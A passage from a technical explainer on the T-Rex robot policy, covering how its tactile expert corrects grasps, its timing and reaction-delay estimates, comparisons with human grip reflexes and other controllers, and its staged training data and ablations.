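The training method may also lead the tactile expert to correct too little. During training, it starts from a draft that mixes a person's actual movement with noise, so the draft is always right apart from the noise. On the robot, the draft comes from the action expert, which can make systematic errors, such as closing too far on a soft tube of toothpaste. A network that has learned to rely on the draft might remove only part of such an error. Niu and colleagues reduce this mismatch somewhat by also giving the tactile expert stored context from a real run of the slow stream during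 training. They do not report how large its corrections are in practice.

### Which steps a revision covers

The T-Rex paper is inconsistent about which steps a revision covers. In an equation in the main text, every revision covers the chunk's original 16 steps. A revision made after 8 steps would replace the remaining 8 and also recalculate the 8 that the robot has already carried out, which the controller can discard. In the appendix's algorithm, the same revision produces 16 steps starting from the current one, so it extends 8 steps past the end of the original chunk.

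The equation fits the rest of the design better. The draft describes a movement that starts at the beginning of the chunk. If the robot started that movement at the current step, its fingers would move back toward the angles planned for 8 steps earlier, unless the tactile expert had also learned to shift the plan in time. The algorithm handles a late plan better, because it always leaves 16 steps in reserve, while the equation leaves only 4 after the last revision. According to *[Paper Notes] T-Rex* (2026), the released code includes the programs that run the model and the robot, so it should show which version the robot uses.

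### Storing the visual context

The tactile expert needs some information about the scene, because the same force can call for different responses. A rising force on the thumb is a good sign when the robot is squeezing toothpaste and a bad one when it is holding an egg. Processing the images again for every touch update would take too long, so T-Rex processes them once and stores the results.

This works because of how attention combines tokens. The transformer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, all of them lists of numbers. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it adds to the token. Once the keys and values for an image exist, later tokens can use them without reprocessing the image. Language models routinely store keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid reprocessing the whole text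 for every new word.

Caching is harder with flow matching, because the model's internal state changes with every step from noise to movement. *Reflex* (2026) presents a system for running flow-matching robot policies in real time. The networks that process the images do not depend on τ, so their results remain valid while a movement is being generated. *Reflex* therefore separates these networks from the parts that the computer has to recalculate.

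T-Rex's cache follows the same logic. The keys and values for the images and instruction do not change while the robot carries out a chunk. Those for the draft depend on τ, so the slow stream encodes the draft again at τ = 0.4 after its sixth step and stores the new keys and values. Without this update, the tactile expert would receive context from a noisier stage of the draft.

The image network and the latent and action experts do not run during a touch update. Each generation step uses every parameter of the active expert once per token, so six steps of the action expert take about 8.5 billion parameter uses per token, while four steps of the tactile expert take about 2.5 billion. The total saving is larger because the slow stream also processes three images and an instruction.

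### Coordinating the two streams

According to humanoid.guide, Jim Fan described T-Rex as running on two asynchronous clocks. The fast and slow streams still depend on the same draft and cache. If the fast stream read this shared memory while the slow stream was updating it, it could combine a new draft with images from the previous chunk, and the resulting movement might suit neither.

A lock prevents this by letting only one program use the shared memory at a time. The slow stream takes the lock to save its draft and cache. The fast stream takes it to copy them, then releases it and finishes the movement using its copy.

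In the paper's algorithm, each stream holds the lock only for these brief moments, so touch updates could continue while the slow stream drafts the next chunk. The accompanying text describes a stricter arrangement, in which the model handles one request at a time and a touch update must wait for any slow run in progress to save its results. If the robot works this way, touch corrections pause whenever the model is planning, and a glass that started to slip would keep slipping until the plan was ready. The two clocks would then be less independent than Fan's description suggests.

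Each revision also changes the targets that the motor controllers are following. In the one-number example, the target jumps from 0.60 to 0.55, and a change this abrupt can make a robot jerk. Niu and colleagues pass the arm commands through a low-pass filter, which smooths sudden changes but adds a small delay.

### Training for two speeds

The training loss has one term for each expert:

L = L_act + L_tac + 0.5 L_future

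L_act and L_tac measure the velocity errors of the action and tactile experts, and L_future measures the error in the latent expert's forecast. The training program runs the slow stream to obtain the draft's context but blocks the tactile expert's error from changing the latent and action experts. This protects the visual skills those two experts have already learned from human video, which contains no touch readings.

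On the robot, the action expert handles only values of τ above 0.4, but it trains on the full range. Training samples noisier mixtures more often, so about three quarters of the examples fall above 0.4. The rest train the action expert to finish a movement without touch. Niu and colleagues kept this ability partly to stay consistent with the earlier training on video. In principle, it could also be a backup if a touch sensor failed during a task, though they do not report testing this.

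At the tactile expert's last update in a chunk, the touch readings are current but the stored images are at least 12 steps old. The images might show fingers just above a paper cup while the readings show a firm grip. A model trained only on images and touch from the same moment would rarely have encountered this combination and might respond badly.

To prepare for it, the training program offsets the touch readings from the images by 0, 4, 8 or 12 steps, chosen at random with equal probability. The same four delays occur within a chunk on the robot, but they do not include the time that the slow stream needs to process the images. The images are somewhat old by the time the first draft is ready, so even the first touch update combines touch readings with older images.

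### Earlier two-speed designs

Reactive Diffusion Policy is the closest predecessor. A network first learns to compress a sequence of movements into a short code and to decode it again. The decoder also receives current touch readings, so the same code can lead to different movements as the contact changes. When the robot is working, the slow part, a separate diffusion model, predicts a code, and the fast part repeatedly decodes it.

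In both systems, a slow model produces an incomplete plan, which is compressed in Reactive Diffusion Policy and still partly noisy in T-Rex, and a fast model completes it using touch. Because both experts in T-Rex learn the same velocity, the team can add a tactile expert to an existing flow-matching model without first training a separate encoder and decoder for movements. T-Rex's fast part can also use the stored images and instruction, whereas the decoder in Reactive Diffusion Policy gets information about the scene only through the compressed plan.

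Reactive Diffusion Policy also uses different hardware, a parallel gripper with only one opening to adjust, so most of its corrections change the grip's width or move the arm. T-Rex has to coordinate 44 finger joints. If the thumb presses harder on an egg, the index finger has to resist the extra force or the egg will move sideways.

Dual-system VLAs also divide the work between slow and fast parts. The fast part is called System 1 and the slow part System 2, after the psychological terms for quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (2025), a vision-language model interprets the images and the instruction, and a separate action module turns the result into movement. Fast-in-Slow (2025) instead builds the fast module into the slow model, so the two share some parameters.

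Niu and colleagues criticize this family of designs for completely separating fast motor responses from reasoning. The criticism fits GR00T N1 better than Fast-in-Slow, which was designed to combine them. Zhuoyang Liu, a joint first author of T-Rex, also co-wrote the Fast-in-Slow paper, and Fan co-wrote the GR00T N1 paper, so the team knows both systems well. T-Rex lies between the two designs, since its experts have separate parameters but share information through attention.

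The main difference between T-Rex and these VLAs is that its fast part receives touch readings from the fingertips. GR00T N1 and Fast-in-Slow also use a fast part to produce movements at a high rate, but without those readings.

### What the fast stream cannot correct

The fast stream receives no new images, so it can respond only to what affects the fingertips. If someone nudges the egg tray while the robot is lowering an egg, the force on the fingers stays the same and the hand continues toward the tray's old position until the next plan. Touch also helps little with aiming when nothing has moved. In one failed trial, the robot held an egg without breaking it but did not place it correctly in the tray, which Niu and colleagues attribute to imprecise positioning.

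The fast stream also depends on the existing draft. If a key slips out of the robot's fingers, the forces drop to zero and the tactile expert can detect the loss of contact, but it cannot locate the key. The robot needs a new image and a new plan to pick it up. Until then, the tactile expert can only revise a movement planned for a hand that still holds the key.

Corrections do not automatically carry over to the next chunk. Suppose touch readings have led the controller to tighten a grip from 0.50 to 0.60. The action expert drafts the next chunk without touch readings, so it may plan for 0.50 again unless the tighter grip is visible in the images. The grip does not have to loosen, because the tactile expert finishes the draft before the robot uses it, but the tactile expert has to make the same correction again. The force history helps because it covers about half a second, so it includes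 readings from before the new chunk.

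## How quickly the hand can react

Niu and colleagues specify T-Rex's timing in steps rather than seconds. Each plan covers 16 steps, and touch corrections come every 4 steps. The number of corrections per second therefore depends on how many steps the robot takes per second. The team does not state that rate, and the published evidence supports two very different values.

### Two incompatible sets of rates

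The rates that Spider's Web reported, about 5 plans and 20 touch corrections a second, had appeared well before November. On 5 July, 钛媒体's *李飞飞、Jim Fan、徐丹飞联手，给具身智能指了一条新路* (2026), a Chinese technology article, gave 5 plans and at least 20 corrections a second. It attributed these rates to the paper and "related technical interpretations" of it, but neither number is in the June paper.

These figures may have started as a rule of thumb. Three weeks later, QbitAI's *李飞飞第一篇“触觉”论文* (2026) explained that, in robots generally, vision models often need hundreds of milliseconds per image, which limits them to 5 to 10 images a second, while touch has to run at 20 times a second or more to catch an object as it starts to slip. The article is unreliable on details, though. It gives T-Rex 70% on the lock task and the best vision-only system 0%, while the paper gives 47% and 19%.

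The paper points to lower rates. If the robot carries out f steps a second, it makes f/16 plans and f/4 corrections a second:

| Steps per second | Plans per second | Corrections per second | Time between corrections | Length of a chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 133 ms | 533 ms |
| 80 | 5 | 20 | 50 ms | 200 ms |

The robot probably carries out 30 steps a second, because Niu and colleagues recorded their demonstrations at that rate. A policy trained to predict the next 16 recorded steps therefore predicts about half a second of movement. At 80 steps a second, the robot would repeat those movements 2.7 times as fast as the operator made them. Engineers sometimes speed up learned movements, although this makes the fingers hit harder. Nothing in the paper suggests that the team did this.

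A second clue is that the team says the training delays between images and touch, which are 0, 4, 8 or 12 frames, match those on the robot. At 30 frames a second, 4 frames last 133 milliseconds. If the robot made 20 corrections a second, the corresponding delay would be only 50 milliseconds, so the delays would match in number of steps but not in duration.

Corrections at steps 0, 4, 8 and 12 don't fit a robot that runs at 30 steps a second and plans 5 times a second, even if it drops each plan early. It would need a new plan every 6 steps and a correction every 1.5 steps. The motor loop doesn't explain the mismatch either, since it runs at 300 cycles per second whether its targets change 7 times a second or 20.

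The figures 5 and 20 may also describe how fast the model can compute, with a plan taking about 200 milliseconds and a correction about 50. In that case, the robot might make fewer corrections than the computer can produce. According to humanoid.guide, Jim Fan described four touch updates for each vision update, which fits both rows of the table.

On this evidence, 7.5 corrections a second is more likely than 20, but this is an inference. The original project page by Niu and colleagues describes the interaction as "high-frequency" without giving a number, and their newer page still links to the first version of the paper. The code is public, and a setting in the robot program could show the intended step rate, but only a log from the robot would show whether the computer kept up with it. An independent reproduction (physer, *T-Rex reproduction artifacts*) doesn't settle the question because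 its closed-loop tests used a different hand in simulation.

Niu and colleagues trained the model on 24 NVIDIA H100 processors but do not name the computer that ran it on the robot. They also do not report the step rate, the computation time for a plan or a correction, or the time from a change at the fingertip to a change in grip.

### From a slip to a tighter grip

That last number matters most when the hand is holding an egg, and it can be estimated from its parts. Suppose an object starts to slip just after the fingertip sensor takes a reading.

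At 30 readings a second, the first reading after a slip begins comes up to 33 milliseconds later, or 17 on average. The sensor's processing then adds the 20 to 50 milliseconds that the Shanghai AI Laboratory monograph gives for the Wave.

The reading then waits for the tactile expert's next run. If slips happen at random moments, the wait averages half the time between corrections, or 67 milliseconds at 7.5 corrections a second and 25 milliseconds at 20.

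The next delay comes from computation, because each of the tactile expert's four steps has to read all 0.62 billion parameters from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the four steps read about 5 gigabytes per correction, which takes 5 milliseconds on a processor that reads a terabyte a second. Real programs take longer because they also process the touch readings, start each operation and send the result to the robot. The estimate below assumes 20 milliseconds, or 50 at worst.

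Finally, the fingers have to move. The motor loop picks up a new target within 3 milliseconds, but a joint needs time to accelerate, and the soft skin has to compress before the force rises. The estimate assumes 30 milliseconds in total, or 50 at worst.

| Source of delay | 7.5 corrections a second: average | Longest | 20 corrections a second: average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a touch reading | 17 | 33 | 17 | 33 |
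| Sensor processing | 35 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Wait for a correction | 67 | 133 | 25 | 50 |
| Computation (assumed) | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Motors and fingers (assumed) | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Total, in milliseconds | 169 | 316 | 127 | 233 |

The totals are rough, but they show that update rate is a poor guide to reaction time. Going from 7.5 to 20 corrections a second, a 2.7-fold increase, shortens the average delay by only a quarter. Similarly, a video call can refresh the picture 30 times a second and still show what happened half a second ago.

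Without the fast stream, which is the main idea of T-Rex, a robot running at 30 steps a second would use new touch readings once per chunk, and the average wait would be 267 milliseconds instead of 67. Even if planning took no longer than a correction, the total would be 369 milliseconds. The fast stream updates four times as often, which cuts the average delay by a little more than half, to 169 milliseconds.

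Two features of the system could add to these totals. The first is the lock, if it makes touch updates wait for any plan in progress. A plan that takes 200 milliseconds would then block corrections for more than a third of every 533-millisecond chunk.

This arrangement also means the press figures can be right only if the model plans quickly enough. If it handles one request at a time and a correction takes 20 milliseconds, 20 corrections take up 400 milliseconds of every second, which leaves 600 for the five plans, or 120 milliseconds each. That may be feasible on a fast processor, but it would leave no spare time.

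The second is the low-pass filter on the arm commands. Niu and colleagues do not give its cutoff, but a simple filter with a cutoff at 5 cycles a second, for instance, would delay slow changes by about 32 milliseconds. The filter will delay a correction that lifts the wrist but may not affect one that closes the fingers.

A less obvious delay may come from the demonstrations. Gloves and wrist trackers captured the operators' movements, but the team mentions no device that let the operators feel what the robot was touching. An operator who sees an object slip needs at least a fifth of a second to respond, so the recorded touch readings change before the hand tightens. A policy that imitates the recording faithfully will learn this delay too, and faster computing would not remove it. In some demonstrations, the operator probably tightens the grip before the object slips, which would give the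 policy a better example to imitate.

### What a delay costs

If friction carries only a fraction c of an object's weight, the rest accelerates the object downward at (1 − c)g, where g is 9.81 meters per second squared. After a time t it has slid:

d = ½(1 − c)gt²

An object in a mild slip, with friction still supporting 90% of its weight, accelerates downward at about 1 meter per second squared.

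| Time | Distance | What the time represents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1.2 mm | Between corrections, at 20 a second |
| 133 ms | 9 mm | Between corrections, at 7.5 a second |
| 200 ms | 2 cm | Between plans, at 5 a second |
| 533 ms | 14 cm | Between plans, at 1.9 a second |

The lower pair of rates makes touch corrections more valuable, because an object is usually still in the hand after sliding 9 millimeters but has left it after sliding 14 centimeters.

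With the full delays from the previous table, the object slides about 8 millimeters on average at 20 corrections a second and 14 millimeters at 7.5. In the longest cases, it slides 27 and 49 millimeters. A chicken egg is a little under 60 millimeters long. If two fingers hold an upright egg around its middle and it slides down 14 millimeters, the fingers are then halfway to the top, where the shell slopes inward. Squeezing harder there helps push the egg out of the grip.

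The object also keeps sliding after the grip tightens, because friction has to stop it as well as hold it. The extra distance equals the distance it has already slid, multiplied by the original shortfall in friction and divided by the new surplus. If friction rises from 90% to 110% of the object's weight, the shortfall and the surplus are equal, so the object slides the same distance again before it stops. If friction rises to 150%, it slides only a fifth as far again. A late correction therefore has to be strong, which risks crushing an egg or a paper cup.

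The hand has less time to react to a more severe slip. If friction carries only half the weight, every distance in the table is five times as large, and the object slides 4.4 centimeters in 133 milliseconds. Many surfaces also grip less once they start sliding, so a mild slip can turn into a severe one. In one failed trial of the lock task, the key slid out of the robot's fingers. Niu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of fine dexterity in the teleoperated data and give no timing, so it is unclear whether a quicker response would have prevented the slip.

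A delay does less harm when the hand is squeezing, as long as the fingers move slowly. Suppose a finger closes at 1 centimeter a second and the policy has misjudged where the shell is. In 169 milliseconds, the finger travels 1.7 millimeters past first contact. With the skin stiffness assumed earlier, 0.25 millimeters per newton, this adds about 7 newtons of force, well below the 23 or so that might break a weak egg. At 127 milliseconds it adds 5 newtons. At 5 centimeters a second, the finger would travel far enough during either delay to break the shell.

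### How people respond to slip

Roland Johansson and Göran Westling, physiologists at Umeå University in Sweden, ran the classic experiments on human grip in the 1980s. Volunteers lifted a small object between thumb and index finger while instruments measured their grip force and the load on their fingers. The researchers changed the object's surface between lifts, for example from sandpaper to silk, so that a grip suited to one surface could be too weak for the next.

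When the object slipped slightly, the volunteers tightened their grip about 70 milliseconds later, often without noticing the slip. Johansson and Westling also recorded from single nerve fibers in the arm and found bursts of activity from the touch receptors just before these adjustments (*Signals in tactile afferents from the fingers eliciting adaptive motor responses during precision grip*, 1987). In earlier experiments, volunteers with numbed fingers adapted poorly to changes in friction, which suggests the signal came mainly from the skin.

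A person's response begins at 70 milliseconds, but a substantial change in force takes 100 milliseconds or more, according to a later review by Johansson and Randall Flanagan, *Coding and use of tactile signals from the fingertips in object manipulation tasks* (2009). The longer time is the fairer comparison with the estimates for T-Rex, which include the movement of the fingers. By that measure, T-Rex is somewhat slower than a person when it makes 20 corrections a second, and takes perhaps one and a half times as long as a person when it makes 7.5.

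More frequent corrections alone would not bring T-Rex's delay far below the human figure. If touch readings never had to wait for the tactile expert, the average delay would still be 102 milliseconds, half of it from the sensor. To reduce it further, the team would have to read the fingertip sensors more than 30 times a second and speed up the image processing inside them.

People compensate for slow reactions by predicting. They tighten their grip as they start to lift, before the load can cause a slip, and usually squeeze only 10 to 40% harder than necessary. If someone drops a ball into a cup they are holding with the other hand, their grip tightens before the ball lands. Reactions to slip mostly deal with what people failed to predict, such as a wet glass.

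T-Rex can do some of this too, since its action expert plans half a second ahead and has learned from people who grip in advance. If a robot holds an egg with twice the minimum force, friction can drop by almost half before the robot has to react. The comparison with human reflexes therefore matters most for objects that allow little extra force, like the soft cups.

Recent work in mice shows that animals also process touch outside the brain. idw's *Get a feel for it!* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence examined two parts of the touch system: Meissner corpuscles, which sense contact in the paw, and Zic2 neurons, which process touch in the spinal cord. Mice could still perform dexterous tasks, such as pulling in a string, when the researchers affected only one of the two, but their movements faltered when both were affected.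 The finding supports the general idea of handling some touch signals close to the hand, but idw gives no reaction times for robots to match.

### Hand-written reflexes

Engineers have long built robots that respond to touch using simple rules that run close to the motors. In *Human-Inspired Robotic Grasp Control With Tactile Sensing* (2011), Joseph Romano, Kaijen Hsiao and colleagues modeled such a controller on the Johansson and Westling experiments. They used the PR2, a research robot with a two-jawed gripper. Pressure sensors in the fingertips took about 24 readings a second, and an accelerometer in the hand took 3,000. The control program used both signals and ran 1,000 times a second. It moved through six fixed states, from closing the gripper to opening it again, and tightened the grip when the signals indicated slip.

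The pressure sensors in that system were slower than T-Rex's. A fast loop is useful only if at least one sensor can keep up with it, and the accelerometer made up for the slower pressure sensors by picking up vibrations they missed.

A more recent design separates planning from reflexes much as T-Rex does. For *Towards Robust Autonomous Grasping with Reflexes Using High-Bandwidth Sensing and Actuation* (2023), Andrew SaLoutos, Hongmin Kim and colleagues at MIT built a light, fast arm with a two-fingered gripper. Its planner runs less than once a second, while its reflexes, which respond to force, contact and proximity, run more than 300 times a second. If a finger bumps into an object early, the reflexes can adjust the grasp without a new plan. With the reflexes, the robot could grasp successfully from a 55% larger range of positions. In a clutter-clearing test, it picked up more than 100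 items, and over 90% of its grasps succeeded.

Rules of this kind are fast because they need little computation. A processor can compare a force with a threshold in far less than a millisecond. The rules are also easy to inspect, so an engineer can check in advance how hard the gripper will squeeze.

The right response to slip depends on the task. A rule that tightens the grip whenever something slides would help with the egg but ruin several of T-Rex's other tasks. To deal a playing card, the robot has to slide the top card off the stack with its thumb. To separate paper-thin plastic cups, it has to twist one against the next. Both motions require slip, which the rule would stop. An engineer could write exceptions, but each hand has 22 joints, so it would still be unclear which finger should move and in which direction.

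### Learned controllers with published rates

Reactive Diffusion Policy plans about once or twice a second and uses touch to make corrections about 20 to 30 times a second. The part that makes these corrections is much smaller than T-Rex's tactile expert. Its developers tested the system on peeling, wiping and lifting with two arms.

The fastest published rate for a learned controller of five-fingered hands is 200 commands a second, in Helix, which the humanoid maker Figure introduced in February 2025. Helix has a large vision-language model that runs 7 to 9 times a second and a smaller network that commands the upper body at the faster rate. The smaller network has 80 million parameters, about an eighth as many as T-Rex's tactile expert. Helix 02, announced in January 2026, kept the rate of 200 commands a second and added fingertip touch and palm cameras. Figure showed it unscrewing a bottle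 cap, taking a pill out of an organizer and pushing a set volume out of a syringe.

Figure gives a command rate of 200 a second but, like Niu and colleagues, has not published the delay from touch to movement. Its demonstrations also did not include a controlled comparison, so they do not show how much the touch sensors or the speed contributed.

| System | Slow part, per second | Fast part, per second | Hand | Tasks |
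|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romano and colleagues | None | 1,000 | Two-jawed gripper | Picking up and setting down objects |
| SaLoutos and colleagues | Less than 1 | More than 300 | Two-fingered gripper | Grasping from clutter |
| Reactive Diffusion Policy | 1 to 2 | 20 to 30 | Parallel grippers | Peeling, wiping, lifting |
| Helix 02 | Not stated | 200 | Five-fingered hands | Caps, pills, syringes |
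| T-Rex | 1.9 or 5 | 7.5 or 20 | Five-fingered hands | Twelve tasks, including eggs, cards and locks |

T-Rex is the slowest of the five if it makes 7.5 corrections a second. But its corrections can be more varied than those of a fixed rule, because they use data from all ten fingertips and can change every finger joint and both wrists. The tactile expert's size also limits its speed. If reading its parameters takes 5 milliseconds, it cannot make more than 200 corrections a second on that processor, however well the team optimizes the code.

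A robot could combine the two approaches by running a simple reflex that the tactile expert switches on when the hand holds an egg and off when it deals a card. T-Rex's motor loop is fast enough for this but does not receive touch readings. If it did, and the Wave's sensors ran at their maximum of 180 readings a second with their shortest delay of 20 milliseconds, the hand could tighten about 55 milliseconds after a slip began, under the same assumption about the fingers. The object in the example would have slid 1.5 millimeters by then.

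## What the system was trained on

A fast correction helps only if the tactile expert has learned which movement to make when the force changes. Robot recordings that include touch are scarce, so Niu and colleagues trained T-Rex in three stages and introduced touch in the second.

| Stage | Data | Touch readings | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 22,889 hours of first-person human video | No | Trains the latent and action experts |
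| Mid-training | 100 hours of teleoperated robot data | Yes | Adapts the action expert to the robot and trains the tactile expert |
| Post-training | About 100 demonstrations of one task | Yes | Fits the policy to that task |

### Turning human video into robot movements

Video of people using their hands is plentiful, but it contains no robot commands. For pre-training, Niu and colleagues estimate the commands from the images, following a method introduced in *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

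Software first works out how the head-mounted camera moves through the room and where the wrist and 20 other points on each hand are. If W₀ is the wrist's position and orientation at the start of an action chunk and Wₜ its position and orientation t steps later, both written as matrices, the arm movement is:

ΔWₜ = W₀⁻¹Wₜ

W describes the wrist's position in the room, so turning the head does not count as a hand movement. Reaching for a cup can produce the same ΔW in any kitchen because ΔW is measured from the wrist's own starting position.

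An optimization program finds the finger joint angles that best reproduce the person's hand pose on a Sharpa hand without exceeding the joints' limits. T-Rex uses the same hand, so its action expert learns finger movements in the form the robot will need.

Zheng and colleagues also tried two simpler descriptions of the hand. A policy pre-trained only on wrist movements often gripped tools too weakly or closed its fingers too early. Another policy learned fingertip paths, which a small network then converted to joint angles. This policy did better on some tasks, but small errors in fingertip position often led to implausible joint angles and lost contact.

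The EgoScale videos show 43,237 objects in 9,869 places, including homes, flower shops and electronics repair shops. The estimated hand positions are noisy, so Zheng and colleagues added 829 hours from EgoDex, a dataset recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks hands more accurately.

The videos show how people approach an egg and where they place their fingers, but not how hard they squeeze, so Niu and colleagues leave the tactile expert out of this stage.

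### How much more video helps

EgoScale's main finding is that the benefit of more video is predictable. Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, then measured how well each predicted hand movements in 2,000 videos it had not seen. The average squared error L closely followed a simple formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

D is presumably in thousands of hours. The paper defines it as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, and a squared error can't be negative. With D in thousands, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002.

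Zheng and colleagues also tested the models on a real robot. They used no middle stage and fine-tuned each model directly on demonstrations of the test tasks, which included sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. Average task completion, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

Five data sizes are enough to show a trend but not how far it will continue. The formula reaches zero error at about 3 million hours of data, but the real curve has to flatten before then because people do the same thing in different ways, so no model can predict every movement.

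T-Rex's 22,889 hours of video are about 10% more than the 20,854 hours Zheng and colleagues report. Niu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it should hardly matter, because the formula predicts the extra video would lower the error by only 2%.

### Recording 100 hours of touch

After pre-training, the action expert can predict human hand movements but has never controlled a robot. EgoScale addresses this with a middle training stage, which uses about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data from similar tabletop tasks, filmed from matching viewpoints. Niu and colleagues instead trained on 100 hours of robot data that include touch. In this stage, the action expert adapts to the robot's three cameras and its commands, while the tactile expert learns to finish movements using the fingertip readings. The latent expert continues training to forecast images.

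To record the data, operators wore Manus gloves, which track the fingertips, and VIVE trackers, which track the position and orientation of the wrists. Software converted both into joint angles for the robot. The computer saved the camera images, touch readings, actual joint angles and target joint angles 30 times a second.

The gap between a finger's target angle and its actual angle helps determine how hard the finger presses. If the computer had saved only the actual angles, a light grip and a firm one would look almost the same in the recorded movements. With the targets, the policy can learn how far to push as well as where to put the finger.

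Niu and colleagues planned the recordings by pairing 207 household objects with 22 basic movements, which they call motor primitives. Most of the 4,554 possible pairs make no sense, such as pouring a solid block, so the team used a checklist for each movement and kept 502 pairs. Examples on the project's *T-Rex Dataset* page include folding aluminum foil, wrapping a cable, peeling a bandage, inserting a battery and shaking a matchbox.

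Over ten weeks, operators recorded 7,755 episodes, or about 15 per pair, with a median length of 30 seconds. They changed the object's starting position and orientation each time, used six tabletop backgrounds and usually placed up to five unrelated objects nearby. With several objects in view, the policy has to use the instruction to pick the right one.

The team then removed flawed episodes, including those with corrupted recordings or abnormal movements caused by teleoperation failures. It also filtered out recordings with extremely fast joint movements. This keeps the policy from learning jerky behavior, but it may also have removed some quick reactions to a slip, which would be useful examples for the tactile expert.

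A commercial vision-language model wrote the instructions. For each episode, it received four to six frames from the head camera and the names of the object and the movement, then wrote one sentence describing the action. People checked the sentences and removed any that were imprecise or described things that had not happened.

### Basic movements instead of whole tasks

A policy that has twisted many different objects has a better chance of learning what they have in common, such as how resistance builds up as a part tightens. The same skill could then help with both a lock and a light bulb. If the 100 hours had been spent on complete tasks instead, such as opening a lock from start to finish, a policy that had turned only one key in one lock might have associated the movement with that key's shape.

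Niu and colleagues tested this by recording another 100 hours from only 11 tasks, or about nine hours per task, versus an average of 12 minutes for each pair of object and movement in the T-Rex dataset. They used each dataset for mid-training and compared the resulting policies on six of the test tasks after post-training. They also compared the policies without post-training on four easier tasks that involved picking, sliding, pressing and wiping. The more varied T-Rex dataset led to stronger generalization and better performance without post-training.

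The test without post-training somewhat favors the T-Rex dataset, because all four movements are among its 22 primitives. The paper's description also omits how closely the 11 tasks resembled the test tasks. If the two sets had little in common, the result would mainly show the risk of choosing the wrong tasks, though that risk also applies to general-purpose robots.

### What each stage contributes

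Post-training uses about 100 demonstrations to teach the robot the order of steps in a long task, which it does not learn from basic movements. To open the lock, for example, the robot has to slide a key off a book, pick up the padlock, insert the key and turn it. Assuming each demonstration lasts a minute, recording them all takes less than two hours, not counting the time to reset the scene.

Niu and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 10 to 200, with and without mid-training. Mid-training helped substantially when demonstrations were scarce. This is its main practical benefit, since a robot's owner could add a task by recording fewer demonstrations.

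They also removed the first two stages separately and together, and tested the resulting policies on six tasks. All scores include partial credit.

| Task | Neither stage | Robot data only | Human video only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip page | 46 | 75 | 88 | 96 |
| Apply toothpaste | 16 | 34 | 40 | 66 |
| Split cups | 20 | 45 | 52 | 78 |
| Open lock | 6 | 10 | 22 | 47 |
| Extract card | 14 | 32 | 46 | 70 |
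| Screw in light bulb | 5 | 9 | 20 | 35 |
| Average | 18 | 34 | 45 | 65 |

Human video contributed more than the robot data. The video raised the average by 27 points without mid-training on robot data and by 31 with it. The robot data added 16 points without the video and 21 with it (all gains calculated before rounding). But per hour, the robot data helped far more, since there was over 200 times as much video.

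The two stages also appear to reinforce each other. On the lock, robot data alone added 4 points and video alone added 16. The full system scored 47, compared with the 26 expected if these gains added up. A plausible reason is that the robot can use touch to insert a key only if it first picks it up and brings it to the lock. The average understates this effect because the page task leaves little room for improvement above 96.

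Each average comes from 96 trials, 16 per task, so chance is unlikely to explain differences of 20 points. The interaction on a single task is less certain. Niu and colleagues do not mention repeating the training with different random starting values, which Zheng and colleagues did for EgoScale.

The 100 hours of mid-training recordings give the policy practice with the robot's arms, hands and cameras as well as touch readings. Mid-training would probably still have produced some of the 21-point gain if the team had removed the touch readings from those recordings.

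### A challenge to touch pre-training

Ten weeks of teleoperation is a lot of work for a group that wants to add touch to an existing policy. In October 2026, Yang, Shi and colleagues examined whether such a stage is necessary (*SimpleTouch*). They added a tactile expert to the VLA π0.5 and trained the combined model on only 50 demonstrations per task.

Yang and colleagues start with T3, a network that another group had already trained to interpret images from touch sensors. They freeze T3 and pass on its full output, 197 tokens per sensor, instead of a single summary token. During training, the tactile expert also learns to predict the touch signal at ten moments up to 50 steps ahead, which is meant to teach it how contact changes over time. The robot does not make these predictions while working.

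The main competing system was FTP-1, a touch policy pre-trained on about 3,000 hours of data from various touch sensors, according to the model page *FTP-1 v0426 50kstep*. Yang and colleagues also tested FTP-π0.5, which has the same design but without that pre-training. Their success rates count only completed trials, unlike T-Rex's scores.

| Policy | Uses touch | Touch policy pre-training | Simulation | Real robot |
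|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No | No | 46.3% | 37.5% |
| FTP-π0.5 | Yes | No | 45.2% | Not tested |
| FTP-1 | Yes | Yes | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| SimpleTouch | Yes | No | 77.5% | 71.3% |

The simulation result is stronger because it comes from 600 trials per policy. On the real robot, SimpleTouch succeeded in 57 of 80 trials and FTP-1 in 50, a difference that could be due to chance.

Part of SimpleTouch's lead in simulation may come from how often the policies received new observations. SimpleTouch plans 50 steps at a time, but on the two insertion tasks it carried out only 25 before observing again. The rival policies used their standard settings. When SimpleTouch carried out all 50 steps on every task, its average fell to 71.0%, only 4.3 points above FTP-1.

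Pre-training on touch helped considerably within the FTP design, where FTP-1 scored 21.5 points higher than FTP-π0.5. SimpleTouch lacked this pre-training but made up for it with better use of the sensor data. Yang and colleagues did not test whether pre-training would improve SimpleTouch further.

In ablations on four of the simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 39.0% of trials without touch, 57.5% with only the summary token from each sensor and 74.3% with all the tokens. Without the prediction of future touch, the rate was 68.8%. Even a network trained on ordinary images worked fairly well in place of T3, at 67.8%.

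SimpleTouch and T-Rex both found that simply adding touch readings to a VLA does little good. FTP-π0.5 did no better than π0.5 without touch, and π0.5 did worse in the T-Rex tests when Niu and colleagues added force readings.

Niu and colleagues argue for a dedicated stage to learn touch, while SimpleTouch learned it along with the task. The closest comparison within T-Rex is the version trained on human video but without mid-training, so its first touch data came in post-training. It scored 45, against 65 for the full system. That version was not trained to predict future touch. Such training added 5.5 points in SimpleTouch's simulations, so a better training method might recover some of the difference.

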